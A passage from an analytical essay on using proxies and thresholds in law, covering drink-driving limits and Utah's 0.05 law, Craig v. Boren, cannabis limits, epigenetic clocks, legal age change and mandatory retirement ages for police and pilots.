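The 16% is an average over all the flagged plants, and plants just above the line are probably less dangerous than plants far above it. Suppose 40 of the 116 are just above the line and only one of them is faulty. Reports from these 40 avert £10,000 of loss and cost £39,000, so the government should raise the line even though the duty as a whole is worthwhile. To decide where to draw the line, the government has to compare the cut-off with the probability of harm at the line itself.

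L also depends on whether the burden does any good. The heart drugs in the CAST trial killed more patients than they saved, so L was negative, and no predictive value could have justified the treatment.

Applying the rule requires knowing p, and legislators rarely do. If the evidence only places p somewhere between 1% and 30%, the report's cut-off of 9% lies inside the range. A legislator who goes by the middle of the range will impose the duty. One who wants to minimize the worst possible regret will compare how badly each choice could turn out, and may decide differently. A reporting duty has the added advantage that the reports help narrow the range.

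This problem is worse for very rare harms. If L is a million times C, the cut-off is a probability of about one in a million, and no one can measure a probability that small by counting past cases. For harms that have never happened, including some that compute thresholds are meant to guard against, even the sensitivity of the index is unknown. A large enough L will then appear to justify almost any burden, and the conclusion will depend on someone's guess about p.

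Finally, the rule adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A small burden on 98 different parties each year counts the same as that burden on the same 98 every year. People who object to a proxy are often objecting to this.

### Sex as a proxy for drunk driving

In the 1970s Oklahoma let women buy beer containing 3.2% alcohol at 18 but men only at 21, and defended the difference as a road safety measure. Its most relevant evidence, according to the US Supreme Court's *Craig v. Boren* (1976), was that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for driving under the influence, compared with 0.18% of women. The Court struck the law down by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that "a correlation of 2% must be considered an unduly tenuous 'fit'".

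The 2% is a predictive value, not a correlation in the statistical sense. It is the share of the restricted group whom police arrested for the conduct that worried the state. On other measures, sex looks much more informative. The men's arrest rate was eleven times the women's. With 10,000 of each, police would have arrested 200 men and 18 women, so a rule aimed at men would have covered 92% of the people arrested. But its specificity would have been only about 50%, because it would also have covered the 9,800 men who were not arrested.

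Justice Rehnquist argued in dissent that the majority had applied the wrong test. He thought the Court should have asked whether drunk driving was sufficiently more common among young men than among young women to justify treating them differently. He pointed out that the majority's complaint about fit would apply even more strongly to a ban on sales to both sexes, since police had arrested only about 1% of the whole age group.

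Under the cut-off rule, each side had a valid point. With p at 2%, restricting a man is worthwhile only if the loss averted is more than 49 times the harm of restricting an innocent one. For a woman, with p at 0.18%, the ratio must exceed about 555. If the ratio is between those two figures, the rule favours restricting only men. The elevenfold difference makes this range wide, which supports Rehnquist. But it does not show that the true ratio falls within the range, and if the ratio is below 49, the state should restrict nobody.

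Rehnquist thought the ratio was high, because the law took away only the right to buy weak beer and the state was trying to prevent deaths on the road. But L is only the part of the loss from drunk driving that the restriction averts. Oklahoma banned only the sale, so a young man could still drink beer that a woman his age had bought for him. The state also classified 3.2% beer as "nonintoxicating". Justice Stevens, who agreed with the majority, doubted that the law would deter the 2% at all, in which case L was close to zero.

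The arrest figures may also have exaggerated the difference between the sexes. The majority suspected that police arrested reckless young men but escorted young women home. In a roadside survey in Oklahoma City, 14.6% of male drivers under 20 had a blood alcohol concentration above 0.01%, compared with 11.5% of female drivers, a ratio of only 1.3. That concentration is far below drunkenness, so the gap could still be larger among drunk drivers. Rehnquist argued that many drunk drivers escape arrest. If so, the true predictive value was higher than 2%.

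The decision also depended on the legal standard for classifications by sex. American courts uphold most classifications if the legislature could have had a rational basis for them, but the majority required a classification by sex to serve an important objective and be substantially related to achieving it. The US Supreme Court had already rejected sex-based rules that rested on much stronger statistical relationships. The majority also observed that if statistics were enough, states could favour Jews and Italian Catholics, who had the lowest recorded rates of problem drinking.

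After *Craig*, Oklahoma could still set any age limit that applied to both sexes. A ban on everyone under 21 would have had a predictive value of about 1%, half the figure that the majority called tenuous. *Craig* therefore does not set a minimum accuracy for legal proxies in general. It better supports the view that some indices need a stronger justification than their accuracy can provide.

### Alcohol and the risk of a crash

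Blood alcohol is a more direct index than sex, and researchers have measured how it relates to crashes. American limits are in grams per decilitre, so 0.08 is the same as the limit of 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres in England and Wales. In *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law*, Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues (2022) cite a 2009 case-control study, which compared drivers who crashed with similar drivers who did not. The risk of a crash was 1.38 times a sober driver's at 0.05 and 2.69 times at 0.08. Above 0.08 the risk climbs steeply.

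If these ratios reflect the effect of alcohol alone, alcohol causes about 28% of the crashes involving drivers at 0.05 (0.38/1.38) and about 63% at 0.08 (1.69/2.69). Most drivers who crash at 0.05 would therefore have crashed anyway. The extra risk at 0.05 is less than a quarter of the extra risk at 0.08, so a legislature that lowers its limit from 0.08 to 0.05 gains much less safety from keeping a driver at 0.05 off the road than from keeping off a driver at 0.08.

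Even at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08, a crash on any particular trip is very unlikely. Utah had about 207 crashes per 100 million miles driven in 2016, or roughly 2 per 100,000 ten-mile trips. Multiplying by 2.69, the relative crash risk at 0.08, gives fewer than 6, so a reading of 0.08 has a predictive value below 0.01% for a crash on a ten-mile trip.

A limit can still be justified, because a crash can kill and most people can easily obey the limit by taking a taxi or drinking less. For them, C is the taxi fare, but it is far larger for someone who is convicted. Whether it is fair to convict a person who would have driven home safely is a separate question.

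### Utah's lower limit

Utah was the first American state to lower its limit from 0.08 to 0.05. The governor signed the law in March 2017, and it took effect on 30 December 2018. Thomas and colleagues evaluated it for the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They fitted a statistical model to monthly crash data from 2010 onwards, allowing for trends and seasons, and compared crashes after the law with the model's projection from the earlier years. They estimated separate effects for the 21 months between the signing and the law taking effect, and for the 12 months after that.

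| Change relative to projection | Before the law took effect | After it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes per mile | −11.5% | −9.6% |
| Injury crashes per mile | −10.9% | −10.8% |
| Single-vehicle crashes at night per mile | −12.3% | −7.8% (not significant) |
| Crashes per mile with a driver at 0.05 or more | −24.0% | −14.7% (not significant) |
| Share of crash drivers at 0.15 or more | −24.1% | −22.5% |

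The rate of fatal crashes per mile fell by 19.8% between 2016 and 2019, compared with 5.6% in the rest of the country. Arrests for drink-driving did not surge, and alcohol sales and tourism kept growing. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the law had "demonstrably positive impacts on highway safety".

The study's own tables give reasons to doubt the size of the effect. After the governor signed the law, total crashes fell by an estimated 26 per 100 million miles relative to the projection. In 2016, police had recorded only about 3 crashes per 100 million miles in which a driver tested positive for alcohol, so preventing all of them would have produced about a ninth of the estimated fall. Police miss some drinking, and 96.5% of crashes had no alcohol reading for any driver, but only an enormous amount of unrecorded drinking could make up the difference. The percentages also imply a projection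 of about 226 crashes per 100 million miles, higher than the actual rate in any year from 2010 to 2019. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore be a projected increase that did not occur.

The fatal crashes raise a similar problem. They fell from 259 in 2016 to 225 in 2019, a drop of 34. According to the federal database, which estimates missing alcohol readings, fatal crashes involving a driver who had been drinking fell from about 53 to 46. Crashes in which no driver had been drinking therefore account for roughly 27 of the 34, and a lower alcohol limit is unlikely to explain that part of the drop.

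Much of the improvement also came before the new limit applied, which makes the limit's effect harder to judge. News coverage could explain some of that early improvement. In a 2018 survey, 27% of drinkers already believed that the limit was 0.05, and 22% said in 2019 that they had changed their behaviour, most often by arranging transport in advance. Something unrelated to the law could also have changed in 2017. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for many other influences, such as new driver-assistance technology.

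Later figures have been less favourable. The R Street Institute's *Will Cutting the BAC Limit to .05 Really Make Our Roads Safer?*, published by a think tank sceptical of the policy, reports that drunk-driving deaths in Utah fell to 27 in 2019 but rose to 48, 61 and 69 in the following three years. The Utah Highway Safety Office's *Impaired Driving Prevention* gives a total of 274 alcohol-related deaths for 2020 to 2024, which implies an average of about 48 a year for 2023 and 2024. The size of the rise depends on the 2019 figure, and the federal database puts deaths in crashes with a drinking driver that year at about 48, not 27. Drunk-driving deaths also rose across the country after 2020, so Utah's increase does not show that the law failed.

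Comparisons with other states help with this, but their results conflict. *Utah's stricter 0.05 BAC limit significantly reduces drunk driving fatalities*, an announcement from the publisher Elsevier, describes a study of county death rates in Utah and six neighbouring states between 2013 and 2023. One of the researchers told KUNC, in *New study shows reducing the legal alcohol limit can decrease driving fatalities* (2026), that a lower limit can be an effective way to reduce deaths. However, the study's before-and-after comparison with the neighbouring states uses only crashes from 2016 and 2019, the years with the most and the fewest fatal crashes in Utah between 2015 and 2019.

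Economists who also used neighbouring states as controls found fewer crashes in Utah's urban counties, but the drop was mainly in crashes that damaged only property. It was largest during the day on weekdays, when one would not expect a drink-driving law to have most of its effect. In their abstract, which the blogger washparkprophet (2022) quotes in *Maybe lower BAC standards don't really*, they suggest that some drivers may have stopped reporting accidents to the police. SlashGear's *This State Dropped The DUI Limit To 0.05%* describes a compatible result from a 2024 study in *Health Economics*, in which police-reported crashes fell but insurance claims did not.

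Utah's experience is consistent with a modest benefit but does not establish its size. The case for a 0.05 limit is stronger when based on the risk curve and experience with other reductions. Thomas and colleagues cite a review of 14 American studies in which lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.08 reduced alcohol-related crashes, deaths or injuries by 5% to 16%.

### Why cannabis is harder

Alcohol spreads through the water in the body, so its concentration in a driver's blood is a good guide to how much is reaching the brain. THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, dissolves in fat. After someone smokes cannabis, the concentration of THC in the blood peaks within minutes and then drops steeply while the person is still impaired. Frequent users can have measurable THC in their blood days after they last smoked. NHTSA told Congress in 2017 that blood THC does not closely track impairment.

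Some legislatures have set numerical limits anyway. In Washington State, an adult commits an offence by driving with 5 nanograms or more of THC per millilitre of blood. Such a limit can miss an impaired driver whose blood level has fallen by the time a nurse takes the sample, and catch a daily user who smoked the night before and is now sober. Raising the limit would catch fewer sober users but miss more impaired drivers. Blood alcohol tracks impairment well enough for a legislature to debate where to set the limit, but blood THC tracks it too poorly for any limit to work well.

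Thomas and colleagues explain that Utah forbids driving with any measurable amount of a controlled substance or its metabolites, the products left when the body breaks a drug down. This avoids the need to choose a numerical limit. Some metabolites cannot impair anyone and show only that the driver has used the drug, so the ban is highly over-inclusive as a road safety rule. It makes more sense if the legislature's target is drug use by drivers, but then it needs a different justification from the one for an alcohol limit. Utah has a separate offence of driving while a drug makes a person incapable of driving safely, which lets prosecutors rely on the impairment that an officer observed.

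### Whether an arbitrary line is a bad line

Even with a good index, risk usually rises smoothly, while the legal consequence changes abruptly at the threshold. If crash risk rose evenly between blood alcohol levels of 0.05 and 0.08, a driver at 0.080 would be less than 2% more likely to crash than one at 0.079, but in most American states only the driver at 0.080 would have committed the offence.

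The difference between a driver just over the legal limit and one just under it can be smaller than the measurement error. *Punishment and Deterrence* (Hansen 2014) uses data from more than 500,000 breath tests in Washington State, where officers take two readings from each driver. For a quarter of drivers, the two readings differed by 0.004 or more. The state uses the lower reading, which favors the driver. Hansen found no cluster of drivers just below the limit, so drivers apparently cannot control which side of it they fall on.

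He used this to test the effect of punishment, treating drivers just above and just below a limit as alike except for the penalty. Those just above 0.08 were up to 2 percentage points less likely to be caught again within four years. At 0.15, where Washington's heavier penalties begin, the likelihood fell by about one more percentage point. The danger does not jump at either limit, so any deterrent effect there comes from the penalties the law attaches to it.

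The choice of limit is only partly arbitrary. The evidence can rule out a limit of 0.25, which would leave very dangerous drivers on the road, but it cannot show that 0.05 is better than 0.055. The cut-off rule would give an exact limit if legislators had exact values for C and L, but they do not. The right limit also depends on the driver and the penalty. Hansen notes that Washington uses 0.02 for drivers under 21 and 0.04 for commercial drivers, as well as 0.08 and 0.15, which is roughly what the rule would suggest. A crash in a heavy lorry can do more damage, so L is higher and the limit should be lower, while a harsher penalty raises C and calls for a higher limit.

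A small error in placing the line also costs society little. The net benefit of burdening a case is pL − (1 − p)C, which equals (C + L)(p − p*), where p* is the cut-off. This is close to zero near the cut-off, where the line looks most arbitrary, so it matters little on average which side a case falls on. In the chemical plant example, requiring a safety report from a plant whose probability of a fault is one percentage point below the cut-off wastes an expected £110.

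A driver at 0.080 can still object that he gets a criminal conviction while a driver at 0.079 goes home. This is a stronger objection to the size of the penalty at the line than to having a line. Hansen recommends penalties that rise with alcohol concentration, and argues that lowering the limit to 0.05 would save relatively few lives. His evidence fits the recommendation better than the argument, because his data concern people whom police had already stopped, while supporters of a lower limit expect it to work mainly by discouraging people from driving after drinking at all.

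Legislators can also make the first step smaller. Alcohol Justice (2025), a campaign group, describes a Vermont bill that would create a lesser offence for driving with a blood alcohol level between 0.06 and 0.079. The offence would carry a fine of up to $500 and a suspension of driving privileges, but no criminal record. The group worries that this would imply that some drunk driving is less dangerous, although the figures for crash risk indicate that some of it is.

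An exact drink-driving limit gives people only some of the fair warning that defenders of exact lines often claim. Callow (2014), in *The Drink- and Drug-Driving Offences and the Criminal Law Paradigm*, concluded that Britain's limit is scientifically precise but that most drivers do not understand it. In Utah, just over half of drinkers could give the correct limit in 2019. Even a driver who knows the limit can only guess at his own reading, so the precision is more useful to police and courts than to him. An age limit does not have this problem, because people know their own age.

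## Chronological and biological age: whether a more direct measure makes a better threshold

Officials can easily check a person's age against a birth certificate, but a date of birth doesn't measure the condition of that person's body. A breath test at least measures something that is affecting the driver. Some people of 60 could still do police work that some people of 45 could not. If scientists can measure how far a person has aged, it may seem that legislators should use that measurement instead of the date of birth.

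### Why age predicts death

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that adult death rates rise by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. In modern notation, the death rate at age x is m(x) = Ae^(Gx), where A sets the level and G sets how fast the rate climbs. In rich countries today G is about 0.087, so the risk of dying within a year doubles roughly every eight years (ln 2 / 0.087 ≈ 8). That risk is about eight times as high at 74 as at 50. Few medical tests separate high-risk from low-risk adults as well as age does, and asking for a date of birth costs almost nothing.

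Chronological age is a very good marker of the risk of death, but the passing of time does not itself kill people. Age predicts death because damage and disease accumulate over time, at a rate that differs greatly between species and somewhat between individuals. A three-year-old mouse, for example, is near the end of its life. Räsänen (2019), in *Is changing legal age denying of facts?*, compares ageing in people to that of a bottle of 21-year-old Scotch he had owned for ten years. The whisky is still 21, because its age counts only the years it spent maturing in the cask. People cannot stop ageing as whisky does in a bottle, but genes and habits affect how quickly their bodies deteriorate.

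### What biological age is supposed to measure

Biological age expresses a person's condition as a number of years. A woman of 50 with a biological age of 60 is in the condition typical of people of 60. Sources differ on what "condition" means. *Gauging Biological Age to Predict Future Health* (Morgan, 2025) describes biological ageing as the damage that builds up across tissues and organs. *Legal Age* (Boni-Saenz, 2022), a law review article, refers to clocks that locate someone on the physiological path between birth and death. Others mean how well the person functions. These definitions can give different results for the same person. A man with ruined knees functions badly but may live to 95, while a man with an undetected weakness in an artery may function perfectly until it bursts.

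*Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging* (Gladyshev et al., 2024) reports a survey of researchers in the field that found no majority answer to such questions as what ageing is, what causes it and when it begins. It is also unclear whether one number can describe a person's ageing, since their kidneys may be in worse condition for their age than their immune system. Nor is there a sample of known biological age for checking a test's accuracy, the way technicians check a breath-test machine against a sample with a known alcohol concentration.

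### How epigenetic clocks are built

The best-known measures of biological age are epigenetic clocks, which use DNA methylation. Cells attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to particular sites on their DNA. The tags leave the genetic sequence unchanged but help control which genes are active, and at many sites the share of DNA copies with a tag rises or falls steadily with age. A clock is a formula for converting these shares into an age. In simplified form:

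estimated age = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + bₖmₖ

Here m₁ is the share of copies with a tag at the first site, and b₁ is the weight given to that site. To build a first-generation clock, researchers collect samples from many people of known age, and a computer selects the sites and weights that bring the estimates closest to those ages. *DNA methylation age of human tissues and cell types* (Horvath, 2013) describes a clock of this kind that uses 353 sites and has a median error of 3.6 years. If the clock estimates an age of 56 for a man of 50, researchers call the six extra years "age acceleration" and ask whether people with higher estimates than their actual age fall ill sooner.

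The computer chooses the weights in a first-generation clock to make the errors in predicted age as small as possible, but those errors are supposed to show who is ageing faster. A perfect clock of this kind would give 50 for every 50-year-old, including the marathon runner and the patient with heart failure. Officials could use it to estimate the age of someone without papers, but for anyone else it would give the same information as a birth certificate, at greater expense.

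Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues and its implication for biological ageing*, built a series of clocks from increasingly large samples. As the clocks became better at predicting chronological age, the link between age acceleration and death grew weaker. With the most accurate clock, they could no longer detect it in either of two groups of elderly Scots.

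Later clocks avoid the paradox because their designers trained them on something other than chronological age. For PhenoAge, researchers first combined age and nine routine blood measurements into a score that predicts death, then looked for methylation patterns that match the score. GrimAge uses methylation to estimate smoking history and the levels of several blood proteins, and combines these estimates to predict time to death. DunedinPACE measures the pace of aging. Its designers followed about a thousand New Zealanders of the same age for two decades, calculated how fast 19 measures of organ function declined in each person, and trained the clock to predict that rate from a single blood sample. A result of 1.2 means 1.2 years of decline per calendar year.

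A legislator choosing among these clocks would also be choosing which outcome to predict. A clock trained on deaths might suit a rule about annuities, but someone would still have to show that it predicts whether a police officer can chase a suspect.

### How well the clocks perform

The later clocks contain information that a date of birth lacks. In *An unbiased comparison of 14 epigenetic clocks in relation to 174 incident disease outcomes*, Mavrommatis and colleagues (2025) tested 14 clocks in 18,859 people in Scotland. Clocks trained on health or death clearly outperformed those trained on chronological age, which were of little use for predicting disease. But the researchers found only 35 cases in which adding a clock to risk factors a clinic already knows, such as smoking, weight and age, raised the accuracy of a well-performing model by more than 1%.

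Räsänen, in *Does the distinction between biological and chronological age support legal age change?*, says that epigenetic clocks predict death in later life better than chronological age does. The meta-analysis he cites, by Chen and colleagues (2016), found that the clocks predict death among people of the same chronological age. This shows that a clock adds information to a date of birth, not that it could replace one. He also reports that a woman's risk of breast cancer rises by 15% for every five years by which her biological age exceeds her chronological age. Researchers would find this interesting, but it is a small difference on which to base a legal right.

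Epigenetic clocks have also been unreliable on repeat tests. In *A computational solution for bolstering reliability of epigenetic clocks*, Higgins-Chen and colleagues (2022) compared repeat tests of the same blood samples on six prominent clocks and found that the same clock's results for a sample could differ by up to nine years. They reduced most of these differences to about a year and a half by basing the clocks on broad patterns across many DNA sites, so better engineering can largely solve this problem.

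Measurement error in tests of biological age would matter a great deal in law for as long as it persisted. Suppose a pilot must stop flying at a biological age of 65, her true biological age is 66, and the test has a standard error of three years. She has a 37% chance of a reading below 65 on any one test. If she may take three tests and submit the lowest reading, her chance rises to 75%.

Disagreement between clocks is harder to fix, because both may be working properly and measuring different things. *Eleven Telomere, Epigenetic Clock, and Biomarker-Composite Quantifications of Biological Aging* (Belsky and colleagues, 2018) applied 11 measures to the same group of 38-year-olds and found that they agreed poorly about who was ageing fastest. *Validation of biomarkers of aging* (Moqri and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers had no agreed procedure for validating such measures before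 doctors use them, and recommended more comparisons across different populations. A legislature that wrote a clock into law now would have to choose one without such a procedure, and some people would keep or lose their jobs depending on the choice.

### Räsänen's case for changing legal age

In 2018 Emile Ratelband, a 69-year-old Dutchman, asked a court to make him legally 49. He said that he felt younger, was in excellent shape and suffered discrimination because of his age. According to Boni-Saenz, he was willing to give up his pension until he qualified again. The court refused because, although he was free to feel and act younger, changing his date of birth would erase 20 years of official records (quoted in BioEdge's *If you can change your sex, why can't you change your age?*, 2025).

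The philosopher Joona Räsänen thought there was a serious argument here. In *Moral case for legal age change* (2019), he proposed that a person should be able to change his legal age if he genuinely feels a different age, his biological age differs significantly from his chronological age, and the change would probably reduce the discrimination he faces. The argument, as Räsänen, in *Age change in healthcare settings*, later restated it, has four premises:

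- Legal age causes severe discrimination against some people whose biological and emotional ages do not match their chronological age.
- People should be allowed to escape severe discrimination unless this has excessive consequences.
- Letting these people change their legal age would not have excessive consequences.
- Changing their legal age would relieve the discrimination.

It follows that they should be allowed to change it. The bioethicist Brassington pointed out in *What a drag it is getting old* that the original version was invalid because it lacked the fourth premise.

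Saad argues in *Against the nihilism of 'legal age change'* that Räsänen treats chronological, biological and emotional age as three kinds of age when only chronological age is one. Calling a child mature for her age means comparing her behaviour with that of older children, and no one thinks she has two ages. He adds that a person could claim any emotional age he liked, and nobody could check. Saad prefers to call biological age "physiological age". He accepts that it can differ from chronological age but denies that it is a fact about how old someone is.

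Saad is probably right about what the words mean, but a legislature can define "legal age" as it pleases, just as the whisky trade counts only years in the cask. His objection about fairness is stronger. If two 45-year-olds apply to an employer who prefers young staff, and only one of them feels young, Räsänen's conditions let only that one escape the prejudice. Yet how a person feels has no obvious bearing on whether he deserves protection from ageism. Saad also points out that nothing in the argument prevents people from raising their legal age, and gives the example of a precocious 13-year-old who wants to join the marines.

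Another objection is to the fourth premise. Brassington and Saad would rather remove age discrimination than help individuals evade it, and Simkulet, in *On legal age change*, argues that restricting access to people's birth dates would give the same protection. InSight+ (2019) quotes his practical objection that an employer may notice that a candidate graduated before she was legally born. Räsänen replies to the first point that existing measures against ageism have not worked well enough. He may be right, but his remedy could make matters worse for those who do not use it. Once employers knew that fit people of 60 could become legally 50, they might assume that anyone still legally 60 was in poor health.

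The objection with the widest implications concerns the third premise. In *Age change, official age and fairness in health*, Lippert-Rasmussen and Petersen first repair the argument by imagining an "official age" that everyone understands to be a legal construction, so that the state doesn't have to lie about birth dates. They then describe two groups of patients with an official age of 50 who need scarce organs. One group was born 70 years ago and the other 40 years ago, and an organ would give any patient ten more good years. The younger patients would reach 50 with a transplant, while the older ones have already had 70 years without it. On several theories of justice, the younger group should come first, but a hospital that used only official age could not tell the groups apart.

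In this case chronological age is the more direct measure, because the aim is to measure how much life someone has already had. Räsänen concedes the point about organs but changes the example. If two patients were born 50 years ago and one has spent the last 30 years in a coma, most people would give her the organ. He concludes that it is unjust for the state to rely on a proxy when it has more accurate information, although he allows in a footnote that collecting the information may cost too much.

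Both examples suggest that Räsänen's original proposal was too broad. Legal age is a single record that officials use for many purposes, including pensions, medical priority and eligibility to be president of the United States. A person's biological age might be relevant to one of these purposes and irrelevant to another. Boni-Saenz considers a more flexible option he calls particularization, in which the law would define age differently in different contexts. This would avoid the problem with organs, but it would give each adult several legal ages.

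### Retiring a fit officer at 50

The courts had already considered Räsänen's conclusion about proxies in another form. Massachusetts required its uniformed state police to retire at 50. It retired Robert Murgia, a lieutenant colonel with 24 years' service, even though he had passed a rigorous medical examination four months before his fiftieth birthday and nobody disputed that he was fit for the job. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law, with only Justice Marshall dissenting.

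The majority in *Murgia* applied the rational-basis test, which is more lenient than the test the Court used for sex in *Craig v. Boren* later the same year. Doctors had testified that the risk of physical failure, particularly of the heart and circulation, rises with age, and the majority thought this was enough to satisfy the test. It accepted that the state had perhaps not chosen the best means, but held that the Constitution did not require it to. Before *Murgia*, the Court had sometimes struck down laws that conclusively presumed a fact about a person when officials could have checked it. *Murgia* signalled the end of that doctrine, according to *The Burger Court's "Newest" Equal Protection*, a law review comment on the case.

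Marshall objected that Massachusetts was already measuring function. Officers took an examination every two years until 40 and every year after, and those who failed had to leave. The state conceded that an officer who passed was qualified for all his duties. Everyone still serving at 50 had therefore repeatedly shown that he was fit, and Marshall found it irrational to dismiss these officers for their age, which mattered only as a sign of unfitness.

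The majority only hinted at a reply to this. A medical examination is imperfect, so age can still be informative about people who pass it. Suppose an examination catches 90% of unfit officers and wrongly fails 10% of fit ones, and that 1% of younger officers and 10% of older ones are unfit.

| | 1,000 younger officers | 1,000 older officers |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit | 10 | 100 |
| Fail the examination | 108 | 180 |
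| Pass the examination | 892 | 820 |
| Unfit among those who pass | 1 (0.1%) | 10 (1.2%) |

An older officer who passes is about eleven times as likely to be unfit as a younger one who passes. Age would be redundant only if it did not help predict an officer's fitness once officials knew his examination result, a requirement similar to Prentice's fourth condition for a surrogate endpoint.

The evidence on whether it held in Massachusetts favoured Murgia. If unfitness rose quickly with age, more of the older officers should have failed, as in the table. Marshall noted that rejections showed no general upward trend between 40 and 49, and that nothing suggested officers who passed had served poorly. This is not conclusive, since each year's examination removed the least healthy officers and so kept the remaining group fit. But the state offered no evidence that its test stopped working at 50,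 and no other state made its police retire before 55. Murgia's own medical witness said that assessing one man's risk of heart failure would take several detailed studies. That is a reason to doubt the annual examination, but it would apply to officers of 48 as well.

### The age limit for airline pilots

European Union law forbids pilots from flying commercial passenger or cargo aircraft once they reach 65. Werner Fries, a captain with Lufthansa CityLine, turned 65 in October 2013 and had to stop, although he still held his licence. He sued for two months' pay and lost. *The age limit of 65 years laid down in EU law* (2017), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains the judgment.

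The Court used a stricter standard than the American one, since EU law requires a difference in treatment to be proportionate to its aim. It considered it undeniable that a pilot's physical capabilities decline with age. The limit applied only to commercial transport, where the aircraft are more complex and more lives are at stake. Fries could still instruct, act as an examiner or fly an empty aircraft to another airport. Sixty-five was late enough to be a reasonable end to a career, and it matched the international rules. The legislature did not have to examine every older pilot individually, and it had already chosen to treat pilots individually between 60 and 64. It also did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent, as agediscrimination.info's *Werner Fries v Lufthansa CityLine GmbH* reports.

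The same legislature used age both to select people for closer scrutiny and, five years later, to exclude them. This makes more sense for pilots than for Murgia's colleagues, because a simulator test can show whether a pilot still reacts quickly but not whether he will have a stroke in flight.

The international rules on which the Court relied come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. At ICAO's Assembly in September and October 2025, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, proposed raising the age limit for pilots from 65 to 67 on international flights with more than one pilot. According to Skores in *International Organization rejects increasing mandatory commercial pilot retirement age*, a CNN report, IATA said it had seen no rise in problems after the limit went from 60 to 65 in 2006, and noted that Australia,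 New Zealand and Canada have no maximum age.

The Assembly did not adopt the proposal. Jordaan's *Outcomes of the 42nd ICAO Assembly (AVMED)* reports that the Assembly considered the medical science inconclusive and urged states to help collect data. IATA instead emphasized the broad support for that work. The Assembly expects a report in 2028.

The data on older pilots are thin. ICAO (2025) asked its 193 member states about their experience with older pilots, and only 70 answered. Of the 65 states that gave their age limit for international flights with more than one pilot, or said they had none, 59 set the limit at age 65. Some states could not extract figures by age, and confidentiality rules prevented others from sharing them. Reports of pilots falling ill in flight often did not reach the doctors who certify pilots. ICAO concluded that the data were "too limited to make an evidence-informed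 decision", and its presentation described replacing the age limit with an assessment of each pilot's risk as "Where we want to be, but not there yet".

This weakens one part of the reasoning in *Fries*. The Court respected the limit of 65 because experts had agreed on it internationally, but eight years later the international body could not say whether 67 would be more dangerous. The argument from precaution still holds because it does not depend on having the data. But an age limit prevents regulators from learning how pilots above it would have performed, and ICAO has no information about pilots' health after they retire. The few states that let older pilots fly can supply some evidence, but pilots who continue past 65 are likely to be unusually healthy. Regulators who wait for good evidence before raising the limit may wait indefinitely unless they arrange to collect it.

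### Should the law measure function instead?

Biological age, like chronological age, is a proxy for function. It therefore gets little support from the argument that the law should measure function itself if age matters only because it tracks function. Officials who can directly test what they want to know, such as eyesight or reaction time, do not need an epigenetic clock. When they cannot, the clock must predict the particular failure they are worried about better than chronological age does, and nobody has shown that for police work or flying.

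The argument for direct tests is much stronger, and I think it should have succeeded in Murgia's case. The state already had a test, trusted it and was paying for it. Elsewhere, cost is often the obstacle. A state with two thousand police officers can examine them every year, but giving every adult a maturity test before allowing them to vote would be very expensive, and many people would reasonably distrust whoever designed it.

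Test results are also harder to verify. An official can confirm a date of birth in a minute, and a second official will get the same answer. The result of a fitness assessment depends on the examiner, the equipment and how the candidate slept. Candidates can also manipulate the result in either direction. A pilot who wants to keep flying has a reason to hide his symptoms, while a worker who would receive a pension for failing has a reason to perform badly. Someone may also find a treatment that lowers the reading on an epigenetic clock without improving anyone's health, which is the problem of the surrogate endpoint again.

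Using chronological age also protects privacy. A birth certificate discloses little that an employer could not guess by looking, but a blood sample for a clock such as GrimAge contains evidence of whether the person has smoked, and a full medical assessment may reveal a disease he did not know he had. Chronological age is also easier to plan around. People know decades in advance when they will turn 65, so they can save for retirement and their employers can train successors, whereas a worker who is tested every year cannot count on having a job after the next test.

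One advantage of age limits, which few other proxies share, is that they can treat people differently at any given moment and still treat them similarly over their whole lives. The majority in *Murgia* observed that old age "marks a stage that each of us will reach" if we live a normal span. A retirement age therefore favours everyone who lives long enough for years before it burdens them, whereas a law that bars men from buying beer burdens the same people for as long as it lasts.

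This is a good answer to someone who complains that younger colleagues may work and he may not. It is weaker when the loss is severe. Marshall pointed out that older people who lose their jobs cannot easily find new ones, and often lose their health too. It also fails for those who die young, such as a man who pays towards a pension that begins at 65 and dies at 64.

A biological threshold would distribute burdens differently. One of Boni-Saenz's tests for any definition of legal age is whether it reduces or reinforces the subordination of social groups. At a given chronological age, poorer people tend to have worse health and, on many of the clocks, a higher biological age. They would therefore receive pensions sooner if eligibility depended on biological age, which might be fairer than the present system, but they would also lose their jobs sooner if the same measure decided who may work.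 The people who age most slowly would have the longest careers, and people would no longer all pass through the same stages at the same chronological age.

Legislators can use age to decide when to test people and function to decide whether they are fit. Massachusetts made examinations more frequent at 40, and the EU examined pilots individually from 60. This directs expensive tests to the age groups where unfitness is most common. In the table above, about 8% of the younger officers who fail are really unfit, compared with half of the older ones. If the age is set wrongly, someone spends a morning at the doctor's instead of losing a career.

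### How the meaning of 65 drifts

The risk associated with a fixed age changes over time. Under Gompertz's formula, if the risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, a fall of about 16% in death rates at every age gives people of 67 the risk that people of 65 had before. Rich countries have seen much larger falls over the past century. Massachusetts enacted its retirement age of 50 in 1939, after a commission had declared that no argument was needed to show that men past middle life could not usually do the work. The rule was 37 years old when Murgia's case reached the Supreme Court. In his dissent, Marshall cited studies supporting a limit of 60 for airline pilots, on the ground that medical examinations lose their predictive value after that age. Thirty years later, ICAO raised the limit to 65.

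IATA's appeal to "improved population health" implies that the risk at a given age has fallen over time. Death rates are an uncertain guide to this. Medicine may keep alive people who would once have died before 65, and some of them will be frail, so the average health of 65-year-olds may have improved less than the death rate suggests. States also told ICAO that slower reactions and impaired thinking were a bigger risk in older pilots than physical disease. A regulator would need to track reaction speed and thinking, and longer lives do not prove that people of 67 now react as quickly as people of 65 did in 2006.

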